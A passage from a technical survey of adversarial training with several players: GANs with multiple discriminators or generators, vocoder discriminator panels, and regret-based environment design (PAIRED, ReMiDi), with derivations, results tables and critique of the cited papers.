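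$$\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_g) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p_g \,\|\, p_{\text{data}})$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_p[\log(p/q)]$. The first term grows without limit as the generator stops producing samples in a region that contains real data, so it penalises missing modes. The second grows when the generator produces samples where real data are rare, so it penalises implausible images. The Jensen–Shannon divergence of an ordinary GAN is at most $\log 2$, and it rises only slightly when the generator drops a small mode. D2GAN's two discriminators therefore change the generator's objective, even if both are perfect, whereas GMAN's extra discriminators only help to optimise the original one.

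Nguyen and colleagues tested coverage on images that stack three random digits in separate colour channels, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. D2GAN produced all 1,000, compared with 628 for an ordinary GAN and about 956 for the best of the other methods. The team took the rival figures from earlier papers and described their own network as more powerful than the one they had used on single digits, so the architecture may account for part of the difference. Huang and colleagues also achieved full coverage with a single discriminator, using their relativistic loss. On CIFAR-10, D2GAN's Inception Score was 7.15, compared with 6.40 for DCGAN, a standard convolutional GAN that Nguyen and colleagues built on. Denoising feature matching, which adds an autoencoder to a GAN, scored 7.72.

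Chandana, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Dual Discriminator GANs*, extended the theory by replacing D2GAN's logarithms and linear terms with other functions. The generator then minimises a weighted sum of some other divergence and its reverse. They tested one version on eight clusters of two-dimensional points arranged in a circle, and it covered the clusters sooner than D2GAN did. But they trained it with a learning rate five times as high, which could explain much of the speed.

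The discriminators of D2GAN never affect each other directly. *DuelGAN* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2021) adds a term that makes two otherwise ordinary discriminators respond to each other's classifications. The term rewards a discriminator for agreeing with the other about the same image, and penalises it when its classification of one random image matches the other's classification of an unrelated image. Two discriminators that classified every image as real would be penalised, because they would also agree on unrelated images. Wei and colleagues describe the term as discouraging agreement, but it discourages only agreement that has nothing to do with the image.

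Because of this coupling, the two discriminators no longer form a separable group, and the convergence guarantee is weaker. Wei and colleagues prove that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution only when the weight on the whole duel term is zero, which leaves two ordinary discriminators. In practice, they raise the weight from zero early in training and return it to about zero by the end. They found this schedule improved results by roughly 10% over a constant weight.

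Their comparison also gives a second look at D2GAN. These are FID scores, so lower is better:

| Dataset | DCGAN (one discriminator) | D2GAN | DuelGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19.86 | 22.20 | 7.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 27.45 | 27.38 | 21.55 |
| STL-10 (varied photographs) | 59.79 | 54.12 | 51.37 |
| CelebA | 17.38 | 17.30 | 13.95 |
| VGGFace2 (faces) | 49.99 | 20.67 | 19.05 |

D2GAN's second discriminator helped a lot on VGGFace2, made almost no difference on CIFAR-10 or CelebA, and worsened results on MNIST. DuelGAN improved on both other methods on every dataset, although Wei and colleagues recorded each method's best checkpoint and don't report how much results varied between runs. Adding the duel to StyleGAN-ADA, a much stronger image generator, lowered its FID on larger CelebA images from 4.85 to 4.32, so the method can still help a strong generator, but by less.

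### Discriminators that forget

A different explanation of mode collapse is that the discriminator suffers from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of neural networks to lose what they learned from old data when they train on new data. The discriminator is vulnerable because the fakes it sees keep changing. Mangalam and Garg (2021), in *Overcoming Mode Collapse with Adaptive Multi Adversarial Training*, show the effect with data in two clusters. The generator settles on one cluster, and the discriminator learns to reject fakes there and to rate the other cluster as real. The generator then moves to the other cluster. As the discriminator learns to reject fakes there, it forgets how to recognise them in the first cluster, so the generator can return and the cycle repeats.

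They looked for the same thing on the stacked digits. At intervals during training, they trained a small classifier to identify the digits from the features that the discriminator computes from real images. With a single discriminator, the classifier's accuracy fell almost to its level on an untrained discriminator's features, and the generator then collapsed completely. With their method, accuracy rose before levelling off, and the generator covered nearly all the modes. The drop in accuracy before the collapse supports their account, but it isn't conclusive, because their method changes both the number of discriminators and the way they divide the data.

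The method starts with one discriminator and stores a few real images, at most one for each mode, to check for missing modes. If a discriminator gives one of these images an unusually high score, it has probably been trained on few convincing fakes near that image, which suggests that the generator has dropped that mode. The algorithm then adds a new discriminator with random weights. Each addition makes the next one harder to trigger, and a warm-up period gives the new discriminator time to learn.

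The discriminators also train on different images. Normally, only the discriminator that scores a fake lowest trains on it, so a discriminator that has learned to spot a certain kind of fake keeps training on that kind. A small share of fakes, and all the real images, go to discriminators at random. The generator trains on a weighted average of the scores that favours the lowest score for each fake.

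On CIFAR-10, this lowered the FID of every generator that Mangalam and Garg tried. The largest drop was from 28.91 to 16.35, for a GAN with a fairly deep network. For BigGAN, the strongest generator in the comparison, FID fell from 8.94 to 6.11, and for one well-regularised GAN it fell only from 14.21 to 13.8. The best results required at most three added discriminators. With settings that produced more than seven, BigGAN's FID rose to 14.23, well above its score with a single discriminator. Using many discriminators can thus be worse than using one, at least when they divide the data and some have too little time to train. On the most complicated of their synthetic datasets, every GAN they tested collapsed, including their own.

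### Panels in speech and audio generators

Image generation has largely stopped using GANs, but they are still widely used for the last step of speech synthesis, in which a program called a vocoder turns a spectrogram (a picture of a sound's energy at each frequency over time) into a waveform. These vocoders are usually trained with several discriminators, each of which receives a different view of the same sound.

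The model for most of these systems is HiFi-GAN, which Kong, Kim and Bae (2020) introduced. It has two families of discriminators:

- The multi-period discriminator consists of five networks. The network with period 3, for example, splits the waveform into three sequences, each made of every third sample, and processes them separately. The other periods are 2, 5, 7 and 11. Kong and colleagues chose prime numbers so that the networks would overlap as little as possible.
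- The multi-scale discriminator consists of three networks, which receive the raw waveform and two versions that averaging has smoothed and shortened. These networks examine consecutive stretches of sound, which the multi-period networks cannot do.

The generator minimises the sum of its losses against all eight networks, so the panel is separable and counts as one player, but the networks are not redundant. Each can detect only some of the patterns in the sound, so even a perfectly trained network would miss some errors. Averaging, for instance, removes high frequencies. Kong and colleagues trained the multi-period and multi-scale discriminators to detect a small set of "false" frequencies that made up 0.1% of the training examples. The multi-period discriminator reached 85% accuracy, while the multi-scale one was at 50%, which is chance.

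They also removed parts of the system and asked listeners to rate the results from 1 to 5:

| Version | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real recordings | 4.57 |
| Full system | 4.10 |
| Periods 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 3.90 |
| No multi-scale discriminator | 3.74 |
| No spectrogram loss | 3.25 |
| No multi-period discriminator | 2.28 |

The version with periods in powers of two has as many networks as the full system, so its lower rating must come from what those networks examine. The spectrogram loss is an ordinary error measure that compares the output with the real recording. Removing it lowered the rating more than removing the multi-scale discriminator did, which shows that these systems rely heavily on more than competition between networks.

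The discriminators may matter more than the generator. *Neural Synthesis of Footsteps Sound Effects with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes an experiment in which You and colleagues trained six different generators with HiFi-GAN's discriminators and got very similar quality from all of them. Better discriminators also add no computation for the user, because only the generator runs after training.

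Later work gave HiFi-GAN more discriminators. *Multi-Scale Sub-Band Constant-Q Transform Discriminator for High-Fidelity Vocoder* (2023) added two that work on different kinds of spectrogram. In one set of tests, listeners' ratings rose from 3.27 to 3.42 with one of them, to 3.66 with the other and to 3.87 with both. In another set, the rating rose only from 3.91 to 4.02, and adding the second discriminator brought no further gain. Xu, Huang and Zeng (2025), in *A Universal Harmonic Discriminator for High-quality GAN-based Vocoder*, added a discriminator that follows the harmonics of a voice. It raised HiFi-GAN's rating from 3.37 to 3.78 for singing and from 3.85 to 4.05 for speech. Only ten listeners took part, and the margins of error for speech overlap, but the gain for singing is clear. The larger gain for singing makes sense, because singing depends heavily on accurate harmonics.

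The original discriminator families are still in use. *Harmonic-Percussive Disentangled Neural Audio Codec for Bandwidth Extension* (2025) keeps HiFi-GAN's five periods and adds discriminators that each examine part of the frequency range. *AffectCodec* (2026), which compresses speech while trying to preserve its emotion, trains with multi-period, multi-scale and spectrogram discriminators, and calls using several discriminators common practice.

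In some recent systems, particular discriminators made the results worse. *NLDSI-BWE* (2025) restores the missing high frequencies in speech. Without a discriminator, it scored 3.33 on an automatic estimate of listeners' ratings. Two discriminators that check how the signal evolves and repeats over time lowered this score, whether used separately or together. A pair that checks amplitude and phase raised it to 4.07, though measures of intelligibility and of closeness to the original signal got worse. *GLM-TTS Technical Report* (2025) describes a production speech system from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Its vocoder drops the multi-period discriminator that had mattered most in HiFi-GAN. That discriminator made the results worse with the more detailed kind of spectrogram this vocoder takes as input. The developers kept a discriminator that examines spectrograms at several resolutions,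 and stabilised its training by randomly changing the loudness, timing and phase of the sounds it received.

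## Several generators facing one discriminator

A second generator can help a GAN even if every network trains perfectly, whereas a second perfect discriminator of the same design adds nothing. Two generators that each produce one kind of image can together produce both kinds if the system picks one of them at random for each sample. Together they form a mixed strategy, which a single generator may be unable to imitate. In practice, generators trained against the same discriminator can all end up producing the same images, and the main designs differ in how they try to prevent this.

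### Equilibria from mixtures

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) describes a toy GAN with no pure equilibrium. The real data are three equally likely points on a circle, at 0°, 120° and 240°, and the generator outputs one point. The discriminator is a narrow bump that scores 1 at its centre and almost 0 far away. The payoff is the average score of the real data minus the score of the generated point. If the generator moves first, the discriminator centres its bump on a distant real point and gets about 1/3. If the discriminator moves first, the generator puts its point at the centre of the bump and holds the payoff to about −2/3. The duality gap is therefore about 1. A mixture of three generators, one at each real point, would match the data, and the discriminator would get 0 wherever it put its bump.

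Training can fail to converge even when a single generator can match the data. In another version of the game, the generator outputs three points and the discriminator has three bumps. Suppose the generator starts with all its points at 0°. The best discriminator puts its bumps close to 120° and 240°, so one of those places gets at least two bumps. The generator's best response is to move all its points there. The discriminator then moves its bumps to the other two places, and the cycle never ends. At every step the generator covers only a third of the data, much like a GAN with mode collapse.

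Mixtures guarantee an approximate equilibrium, in which each player's strategy secures a payoff within $\varepsilon$ of a common value whatever the other player does. Suppose that the discriminator has $p$ parameters and that the function applied to its outputs stays between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. Leaving out constants and some smoothness terms, Arora and colleagues prove that the number of generators needed is of the order of

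$$\frac{\Delta^2\, p \log(p/\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The system uses all the generators equally often, and the discriminator outputs ½ for everything.

The proof assumes that for any image, some generator can produce that image almost exactly. An unlimited mixture can then match the data by choosing a real image at random and using the generator that produces it. If $T$ generators are drawn at random from an optimal mixture, the chance that their average payoff against any given discriminator differs from the mixture's by more than $\varepsilon/2$ shrinks exponentially with $T$. Discriminators with nearly equal weights have nearly equal payoffs, so it is enough to check a finite grid of them. The size of the grid grows exponentially with $p$, but once $T$ is large enough, the chance of an error that large anywhere on the grid is small. Some set of $T$ generators must therefore work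 against every discriminator.

Under this guarantee, the discriminator can do little better than guess at an approximate equilibrium, but the images need not be new or varied. The winning mixture could consist of generators that each reproduce one real image. In the same paper, Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with $p$ parameters cannot reliably distinguish the full data distribution from roughly $p/\varepsilon^2$ memorised samples.

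Arora and colleagues also combine the mixture of generators into a single network, which is one layer deeper and has on the order of $p^2$ parameters if each generator also has $p$. This network runs every generator on the same noise and uses one extra random input to switch off all but one of them. With it as the generator, the game has an approximate equilibrium in pure strategies.

### MIX+GAN

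A mixture of the size in the theorem is impractical, so Arora and colleagues also proposed a small version called MIX+GAN. It trains $T$ generators and $T$ discriminators, where $T$ is as large as the graphics card's memory allows, usually no more than five. With $F(u_i, v_j)$ as the payoff between generator $i$ and discriminator $j$, the two sides compete over

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{u_i} w_{v_j} F(u_i, v_j)$$

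Training adjusts the weights $w$ along with the networks. Arora and colleagues found that some generators collapsed and their weights shrank, so they added a term that penalises unequal weights. The theorem motivates MIX+GAN but doesn't cover it, because MIX+GAN adds learned weights and several discriminators, which the theorem doesn't need.

On CIFAR-10, a mixture of five DCGANs reached an Inception Score of 7.72, compared with 7.16 for one DCGAN. A single DCGAN with about as many parameters as the whole mixture scored 7.34, even after a search over 27 combinations of settings, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the mixture also had five discriminators, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the extra generators. For a Wasserstein GAN, which uses a different measure of distance between distributions, using a mixture raised the score only from 3.82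 to 4.04.

### Keeping the generators apart

MIX+GAN's objective doesn't reward the generators for differing. Ghosh, Kulharia and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Diverse Generative Adversarial Networks*, tried to make them differ by giving the discriminator a harder task. Their system, MAD-GAN, has $k$ generators and a discriminator with $k+1$ outputs. Output $k+1$ is the probability that an image is real, and each of the others is the probability that a particular generator made it. The generators' objective is still to make their images look real.

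With a perfect discriminator, this change would achieve nothing. Write $p_i$ for the distribution of generator $i$'s samples. The best possible output for "real" is then

$$D_{k+1}^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x) + \sum_i p_i(x)}$$

This depends only on the sum of the generators' distributions, so it doesn't matter which generator makes which images. The generators reach their optimum when their average matches the data, which can happen even if they are all identical. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix, but argue that it won't happen in practice because the generators start from different random weights and the discriminator can pick up even slight differences between them. Any benefit must then come from the way imperfect networks learn, perhaps because having to identify which generator made an image leads the discriminator to learn more useful features.

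Requiring the discriminator to tell the generators apart seems to help. Ghosh and colleagues compared MAD-GAN with a version that had several generators but an ordinary discriminator. On the stacked digits, MAD-GAN with three generators covered 890 of the 1,000 combinations. The version with the ordinary discriminator covered 700, slightly fewer than the 712 covered by a single DCGAN, so adding generators alone did not help.

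The number of generators had an erratic effect. On one-dimensional data with five clusters, two of which overlap, Ghosh and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between real and generated data, where lower is better:

| Generators | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

The paper describes the results as improving as generators were added, up to four, but three generators did worse than one. With five or more, several generators crowded into the overlapping clusters. The system sampled all the generators equally often, so it produced false peaks there.

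Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2017), in *MGAN*, put the reward for being different into the generators' own objective. A separate classifier $C$ guesses which generator made each sample, and the generators benefit when it guesses correctly. Generator $k$ makes a fixed share $\pi_k$ of the samples, so the distribution of the whole mixture is $p_{\text{model}} = \sum_k \pi_k p_k$. The objective is

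$$\min_{G_1,\dots,G_K,\,C}\;\max_D\;\; \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{model}}}[\log(1-D(x))] - \beta \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathbb{E}_{p_k}[\log C_k(x)]$$

Here $C_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability that generator $k$ made $x$, and $\beta$ sets how much separation matters.

Suppose the discriminator and the classifier are both perfect. The first two terms are those of an ordinary GAN with $p_{\text{model}}$ in place of $p_g$, so they become $2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) - \log 4$. The best classifier is $C_k^*(x) = \pi_k p_k(x) / p_{\text{model}}(x)$, and substituting it into the sum gives

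$$\sum_k \pi_k\, \mathbb{E}_{p_k}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi_k p_k(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}\right] = \sum_k \pi_k\, \mathrm{KL}(p_k \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) + \sum_k \pi_k \log \pi_k$$

The first sum on the right is the Jensen–Shannon divergence among the generators, $\mathrm{JSD}_\pi(p_1,\dots,p_K)$. It is zero if the generators are identical and largest if they never produce the same sample. The other sum is constant because the shares are fixed. Apart from constants, the generators therefore minimise

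$$2\,\mathrm{JSD}(p_{\text{data}} \,\|\, p_{\text{model}}) - \beta\,\mathrm{JSD}_\pi(p_1,\dots,p_K)$$

Together they try to match the data, while each tries to stay away from the others.

Hoang and colleagues prove a theorem for data made of $K$ non-overlapping components, mixed in the same proportions $\pi_k$ as the generators. If the networks have unlimited capacity, the objective reaches its minimum when each generator reproduces exactly one component. They take this as strong support for the design, but any division of the data into non-overlapping parts of the right sizes gives the same minimum, including one that cuts a cluster in half or groups half the dogs with half the ships. The objective therefore doesn't favour recognisable types of image, so if generators specialise in them, the reason must be what the networks learn most easily.

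The assumption of unlimited capacity also hides a conflict between covering the data and keeping the generators apart. With enough capacity, the generators could match such data without overlapping, so any positive $\beta$ would lead to an equally good mixture, but in practice $\beta$ matters a lot. Hoang and colleagues trained four generators on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle. With $\beta = 0$, all the samples gathered around one cluster. With 0.25 they fell near four clusters, and with 0.5 they covered all eight. At 0.75 and 1.0 the samples shrank into four increasingly tight groups, presumably because spreading out risked overlap between generators. With eight generators and $\beta = 0.125$, MGAN covered every cluster sooner than D2GAN did.

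On CIFAR-10, MGAN did better with ten generators than with four. One generator specialised in ships, another in horses, and another in close-ups of cats and dogs. One of the ten had collapsed by the end of training, but it still produced a tenth of all samples because each generator's share was fixed and equal. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, 32 generators did little better than ten. MGAN's generators share every layer except the first, so the system resembles one generator with ten interchangeable input layers.

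Separation can also fail because the classifier is too good. In *Selective Sampling and Mixture Models in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Barsim, Yang and Yang (2018) use supplementary discriminators that each try to distinguish one generator's samples from the others'. They trained two generators on pairs of handwritten digits, and in most tests each generator learned a different digit. But when the supplementary discriminator had enough capacity, it could tell the generators apart without their having to change, so it stopped pushing them apart and both tended to collapse to the same digit. This fits the mathematics above, since two generators can draw the same digit with slightly different strokes and never produce an identical image. In early tests, image quality also fell as they added generators.

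In *Generative Warfare Nets*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare the generators' images directly. Generators that fool the discriminators less often shift their images towards those of the more successful generators, which shift theirs away. On CIFAR-10, the Inception Score rose from 6.40 with one generator and one discriminator to 8.12 with four generators and two discriminators, and extra generators helped more than extra discriminators. The reported score comes from the most successful generator, so the others are used only to help train it.

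### Stackelberg GAN and its bound

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Stackelberg GAN*, dropped the separation term altogether. They train $I$ generators against one discriminator and simply add up the losses. With $\phi(\gamma_i; \theta)$ as the usual payoff between generator $i$, with weights $\gamma_i$, and a discriminator with weights $\theta$, the objective is

$$\min_{\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_I}\;\max_\theta\;\; \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I} \phi(\gamma_i; \theta)$$

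To produce an image, the system picks a generator uniformly at random. The objective is therefore that of an equally weighted mixture, so the generators' payoffs are separable.

Their main theorem bounds the duality gap. Let $t$ be the number of parameters in the discriminator, and let $\Delta$ now measure how far a single generator's part of the problem is from being convex. If

$$I > \frac{(t+1)\,\Delta}{\varepsilon}$$

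then the gap is at most $\varepsilon$ plus two terms that measure how far the payoff is from being concave in the discriminator's weights.

The proof relies on the Shapley–Folkman lemma, which implies that averages of many non-convex sets are nearly convex. For example, if one generator can choose only 0 or 1, the average of ten such choices can be any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1, which almost fills the interval. Zhang and colleagues represent each generator's options as a set in $t+1$ dimensions, one for each discriminator parameter and one for the payoff. The lemma implies that at most $t+1$ generators, however many there are, need to mix their options to reach any point that full mixing would allow. Replacing one generator's mixture with a single choice worsens the total payoff by at most $\Delta$, so replacing all of them worsens it by at most $(t+1)\Delta$. Dividing by $I$ to get the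 average payoff gives the bound. The argument depends on separable payoffs, and in team games where members' choices interact, adding members need not close the gap.

The discriminator terms can be large. In the circle game with single points, three generators can cover all three real points, which lowers the min-max value from about 1/3 to 0. But if the discriminator has to choose a single bump first, all three generators can move to its centre, so the max-min value stays at −2/3. The gap falls from 1 to 2/3, and adding more generators can't reduce it further. The terms vanish if the payoff is concave in the discriminator's weights, as it is with logistic regression but not with a deep network.

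Even without those terms, the bound is far from practice. For a discriminator with 1,000,000 parameters, $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it requires

$$I > \frac{1{,}000{,}001 \times 1}{0.1} \approx 10{,}000{,}000$$

Zhang and colleagues used about ten generators in their experiments. With that many, the bound would guarantee only that the gap is below about 100,000, which is too loose to be useful. The bound still improves on the earlier result of Arora and colleagues, which, as Zhang and colleagues state it, requires $100\,t\Delta^2/\varepsilon^2$ generators. That is ten billion with the same numbers, although $\Delta$ there bounds the payoff function itself and is usually larger. Halving $\varepsilon$ doubles the number of generators required under the new bound and quadruples it under the old one.

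Zhang and colleagues also state a theorem about approximate equilibria, the direct counterpart to Arora and colleagues' result. As printed, the theorem assumes a generator whose output is, on average, arbitrarily close to a randomly chosen real sample, which is possible only if all the real samples are the same. The bound on the gap doesn't need that assumption.

In tests on eight clusters, a single generator collapsed even when Zhang and colleagues made it wider or deeper. A larger generator missed fewer clusters but still averaged some of them together. Several small generators covered all eight clusters and divided them about evenly, though the training objective had no term for this.

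This result is hard to reconcile with the other experiments. When Ghosh and colleagues trained several generators against an ordinary discriminator, they did no better than with a single generator, and Hoang and colleagues' generators all gathered around one cluster when $\beta$ was zero. Both setups had essentially the same objective as Stackelberg GAN. The results may differ because the generators in those two setups shared most of their layers, whereas Zhang and colleagues gave each generator its own weights. Shared layers would make it harder for generators to move apart, though none of the three teams tested this directly.

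On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reran MAD-GAN and MGAN and compared them with systems of similar size:

| System | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DCGAN, one generator | 6.40 | 37.7 |
| MAD-GAN | 6.67 | 34.10 |
| MGAN | 7.52 | 31.34 |
| Stackelberg GAN, same size as DCGAN | 7.02 | 29.88 |
| Stackelberg GAN, same size as MGAN | 7.62 | 26.76 |

Stackelberg GAN's FID of 26.76 is clearly better than MGAN's 31.34, and it also beats DCGAN without extra parameters. But these scores depend heavily on who runs the experiment. Hoang and colleagues reported an Inception Score of 8.33 for MGAN, well above the scores given here for both MGAN and Stackelberg GAN. Wei and colleagues, in their DuelGAN comparison, got an FID of 27.45 from an ordinary DCGAN, almost as good as Stackelberg GAN's. Zhang and colleagues also tried 5, 10 and 20 generators and found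 that 10 worked best. The bound improves with every generator added, so something else must limit performance, such as how well the networks train.

### What separate generators still add

Researchers designed these systems mainly to prevent mode collapse, and a single generator can now avoid it on the same kind of test. R3GAN, the final model Huang and colleagues built around their relativistic loss, covers all 1,000 combinations of stacked digits. Its divergence from the real data is 0.029, compared with 0.91 for MAD-GAN. The two tests used different networks, though, and this matters a great deal, since DCGAN covered 99 combinations in Huang and colleagues' table and 712 in Ghosh and colleagues'. Huang and colleagues' earlier test is better evidence because changing only the loss produced full coverage.

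On CIFAR-10, R3GAN reached an FID of 1.96. Unlike Stackelberg GAN, it trained with class labels, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but labels are unlikely to explain most of such a large difference. Without labels, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75 on a dataset of faces, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2, another GAN with a single generator. Much of the improvement over the older systems probably comes from better network designs, since MGAN and Stackelberg GAN both used variants of DCGAN's 2015 architecture. Several generators might improve a modern GAN too, but Huang and colleagues' comparisons include no such system. *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) later used R3GAN, with its single generator, to generate embryo images.

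Single generators still miss some of the data. Recall estimates how much of the variety in real images the generated images cover, with a maximum of 1. R3GAN's recall was 0.57 on CIFAR-10. On small ImageNet images it was 0.59, slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. A low FID doesn't rule out this problem. StyleGAN-XL, for example, had a lower FID than R3GAN on CIFAR-10 but a recall of only 0.47.

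A single generator fed with Gaussian noise also can't reproduce separate clusters exactly. It is a continuous function, which turns a connected set of inputs into a connected set of outputs, so it has to place a few samples between the clusters. Separate generators avoid this, and Hoang and colleagues found fewer stray points between clusters when they used more generators. The limit is mild, though, because Arora and colleagues' combined network shows that a single generator can make stray samples as rare as desired by switching sharply between its parts.

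A clearer use for separate generators is choosing what kind of image to produce when the data have no labels. Barsim and colleagues call this selective sampling. After training, a user can draw from one generator to get images of one digit. Ghosh and colleagues trained three generators to turn outlines of handbags into realistic pictures, and for each outline the generators produced bags with different colours and textures. They compared this with InfoGAN, which gives a single generator an extra input meant to control the type of image. That input had little effect, and InfoGAN produced nearly identical bags.

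Using separate generators can also reduce the computation needed to generate each image. MIX+GAN with five DCGANs has about as many parameters as one DCGAN five times the size, but it runs only one small generator per image. It still has to train and store all five generators.

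## Players with aims of their own

An added player can have an aim that neither matches the learner's nor directly opposes it. MGAN's classifier, for example, only tries to tell the generators apart, and some safety training for language models also uses payoffs that don't sum to zero. In these general-sum games, the players who train against the learner may not be trying to do it the most harm, so doing well against them, unlike in a zero-sum game, doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case. Any guarantee has to come from the aim the developers choose for the extra player.

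### An adversary that seeks regret

An agent that learns in simulation needs environments to practise in. Random ones are often too simple, and an adversary that minimises the agent's reward tends to make them impossible. Pinto and colleagues handled this by limiting the adversary's strength. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, changed its aim instead. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks. A designer builds an environment $\theta$, such as a maze. The protagonist, which is the agent the developers care about, tries to solve it, and so does a second agent, the antagonist, in its own copy. Write $U_\theta(\pi)$ for the return (total reward) of a policy $\pi$ in $\theta$. The designer maximises

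$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi^P, \pi^A) = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P)$$

where $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's policy and $\pi^P$ is the protagonist's. Strictly speaking, regret is the protagonist's shortfall from the best possible policy, and the antagonist stands in for that policy.

Suppose that the designer can either leave a maze's goal reachable or wall it off, and that the two agents currently earn these returns:

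| | Goal reachable | Goal walled off |
|---|---|---|
| Protagonist's return | 0.3 | 0 |
| Antagonist's return | 0.8 | 0 |
| Payoff to an adversary that minimises the protagonist's return | −0.3 | 0 |
| Payoff to a designer that maximises regret | 0.5 | 0 |

The plain adversary walls off the goal, so every policy scores 0 and the protagonist learns nothing. The regret-seeking designer leaves the goal reachable. Once the protagonist also scores 0.8, the designer gets no reward for that maze and has to find another that only the antagonist can solve. The mazes therefore get harder as the protagonist improves. They don't get harder too quickly, because agents score more for reaching the goal sooner. The antagonist's return is therefore highest in easy mazes, and the designer gains most from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails.

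If all three networks train on regret, PAIRED is a team zero-sum game, with the designer and the antagonist on one side. If the two agents train on their own returns, the payoffs add up to $2U_\theta(\pi^A)$ and the game is general-sum. The equilibria are the same either way, because neither agent can affect the other's return. But Dennis and colleagues found that agents trained on their own returns learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on regret, perhaps because regret also varies with the other agent's luck.

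### What PAIRED guarantees

A minimax-regret policy makes the largest regret over all environments as small as possible:

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi} \max_{\theta,\, \pi'} \big[ U_\theta(\pi') - U_\theta(\pi) \big]$$

Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist plays such a policy if the three players are at a Nash equilibrium and the designer and antagonist are making their best joint response to the protagonist. They treat the designer and antagonist as one player, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game, and then apply von Neumann's theorem.

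The assumption about joint responses is strong because the designer and the antagonist are not a separable group. The designer gains from building a solvable maze only if the antagonist can solve it, and the antagonist gains from learning to solve mazes only if the designer builds solvable ones. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist stand still in every maze and the designer always walls off the goal. This is a Nash equilibrium in which the protagonist has learned nothing. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, although the designer and the antagonist could gain by changing together.

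Without the assumption, Dennis and colleagues still prove that at any equilibrium the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every environment. If it did worse anywhere, the designer would choose that environment, and the protagonist could then improve by copying the antagonist. But this guarantees little if the antagonist is weak, for example if both agents stand still. So they tried two ways of strengthening the antagonist. One gave the role to whichever of two agents was currently doing better, and the other gave it to the best agent in a population. Both versions did worse than the original, though better than a plain adversary. Dennis and colleagues suggest that a changing antagonist can't coordinate with the designer. But the new versions also estimated regret differently, which could equally explain the result.

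Minimax regret is most attractive for tasks with a clear difference between success and failure. Suppose that returns vary less among successes, and among failures, than the gap between the lowest successful return and the highest failing one. Suppose also that some policy succeeds wherever success is possible. Its regret is always smaller than the gap, while a policy that fails a solvable task has a regret at least as large as the gap. Every minimax-regret policy therefore succeeds wherever success is possible. Training for the worst or average return doesn't guarantee this.

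In the main experiments, the designer placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 blocks on a grid, and the agents could see only a small area around them. Dennis and colleagues then tested the protagonists on layouts drawn by people, with ten trials for each of five training runs. All the methods did well on the easiest layouts. These are the success rates on two of the hardest:

| Training environments | Labyrinth | Maze |
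|---|---|---|
| Random | 0% | 0% |
| Plain adversary | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

PAIRED was clearly better, though it still failed most of these trials. Using populations of plain adversaries and agents did not fix the plain adversary's problem, since the mazes those agents learned to solve were only about as long as the ones solved by agents trained on random mazes. In experiments with a simulated one-legged robot, Dennis and colleagues gradually raised the adversary's strength until it matched the robot's. The plain adversary then drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, whereas PAIRED's designer kept the task feasible. The robot trained with PAIRED also coped better with changes in mass and friction.

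### Regret that no agent can remove

A designer that seeks regret may still build impossible tasks. Dennis and colleagues defend minimax regret with an example in which one policy earns 0 in both of two environments, and another earns 100 in the first and −1 in the second. The second policy is the better choice because its largest regret is 1, while the first policy's is 100. But once the protagonist has adopted the second policy, its only regret is the 1 point it loses in the second environment, where no policy can succeed, so a designer that maximises regret will choose that environment.

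Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem regret stagnation. They describe a designer that can build ordinary mazes or T-mazes, in which the agent has to turn left or right without seeing where the goal is. A correct choice earns 1 and a wrong one −1. The agent can do no better than guess, which earns 0 on average, but a policy that happened to choose the correct side would earn 1, so the agent's regret is stuck at 1. The reward in an ordinary maze is at most 0.9, so regret there can't exceed 0.9. The designer ends up building only T-mazes, and the agent may never learn to solve the ordinary ones. This doesn't contradict the result about success and failure, because no single policy can succeed both when the goal is on the left and when it is on the right.

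The protagonist in this example satisfies minimax regret. The trouble is that many policies do, including some that are useless outside the T-mazes, and the objective treats them all as equally good. Beukman and colleagues therefore refine the objective in rounds:

1. Train the agent and the designer on regret as before, until they settle.
2. Fix the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the environments the designer has used.
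3. Remove those environments from the designer's options, and train again on the rest, changing the agent's behaviour only in situations that are still free.
4. Repeat until the designer has used every environment.

If each round reaches equilibrium, the agent keeps its original worst-case guarantee, and no round can raise the largest regret among the environments that remain. The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this with a few rounds of fixed length.

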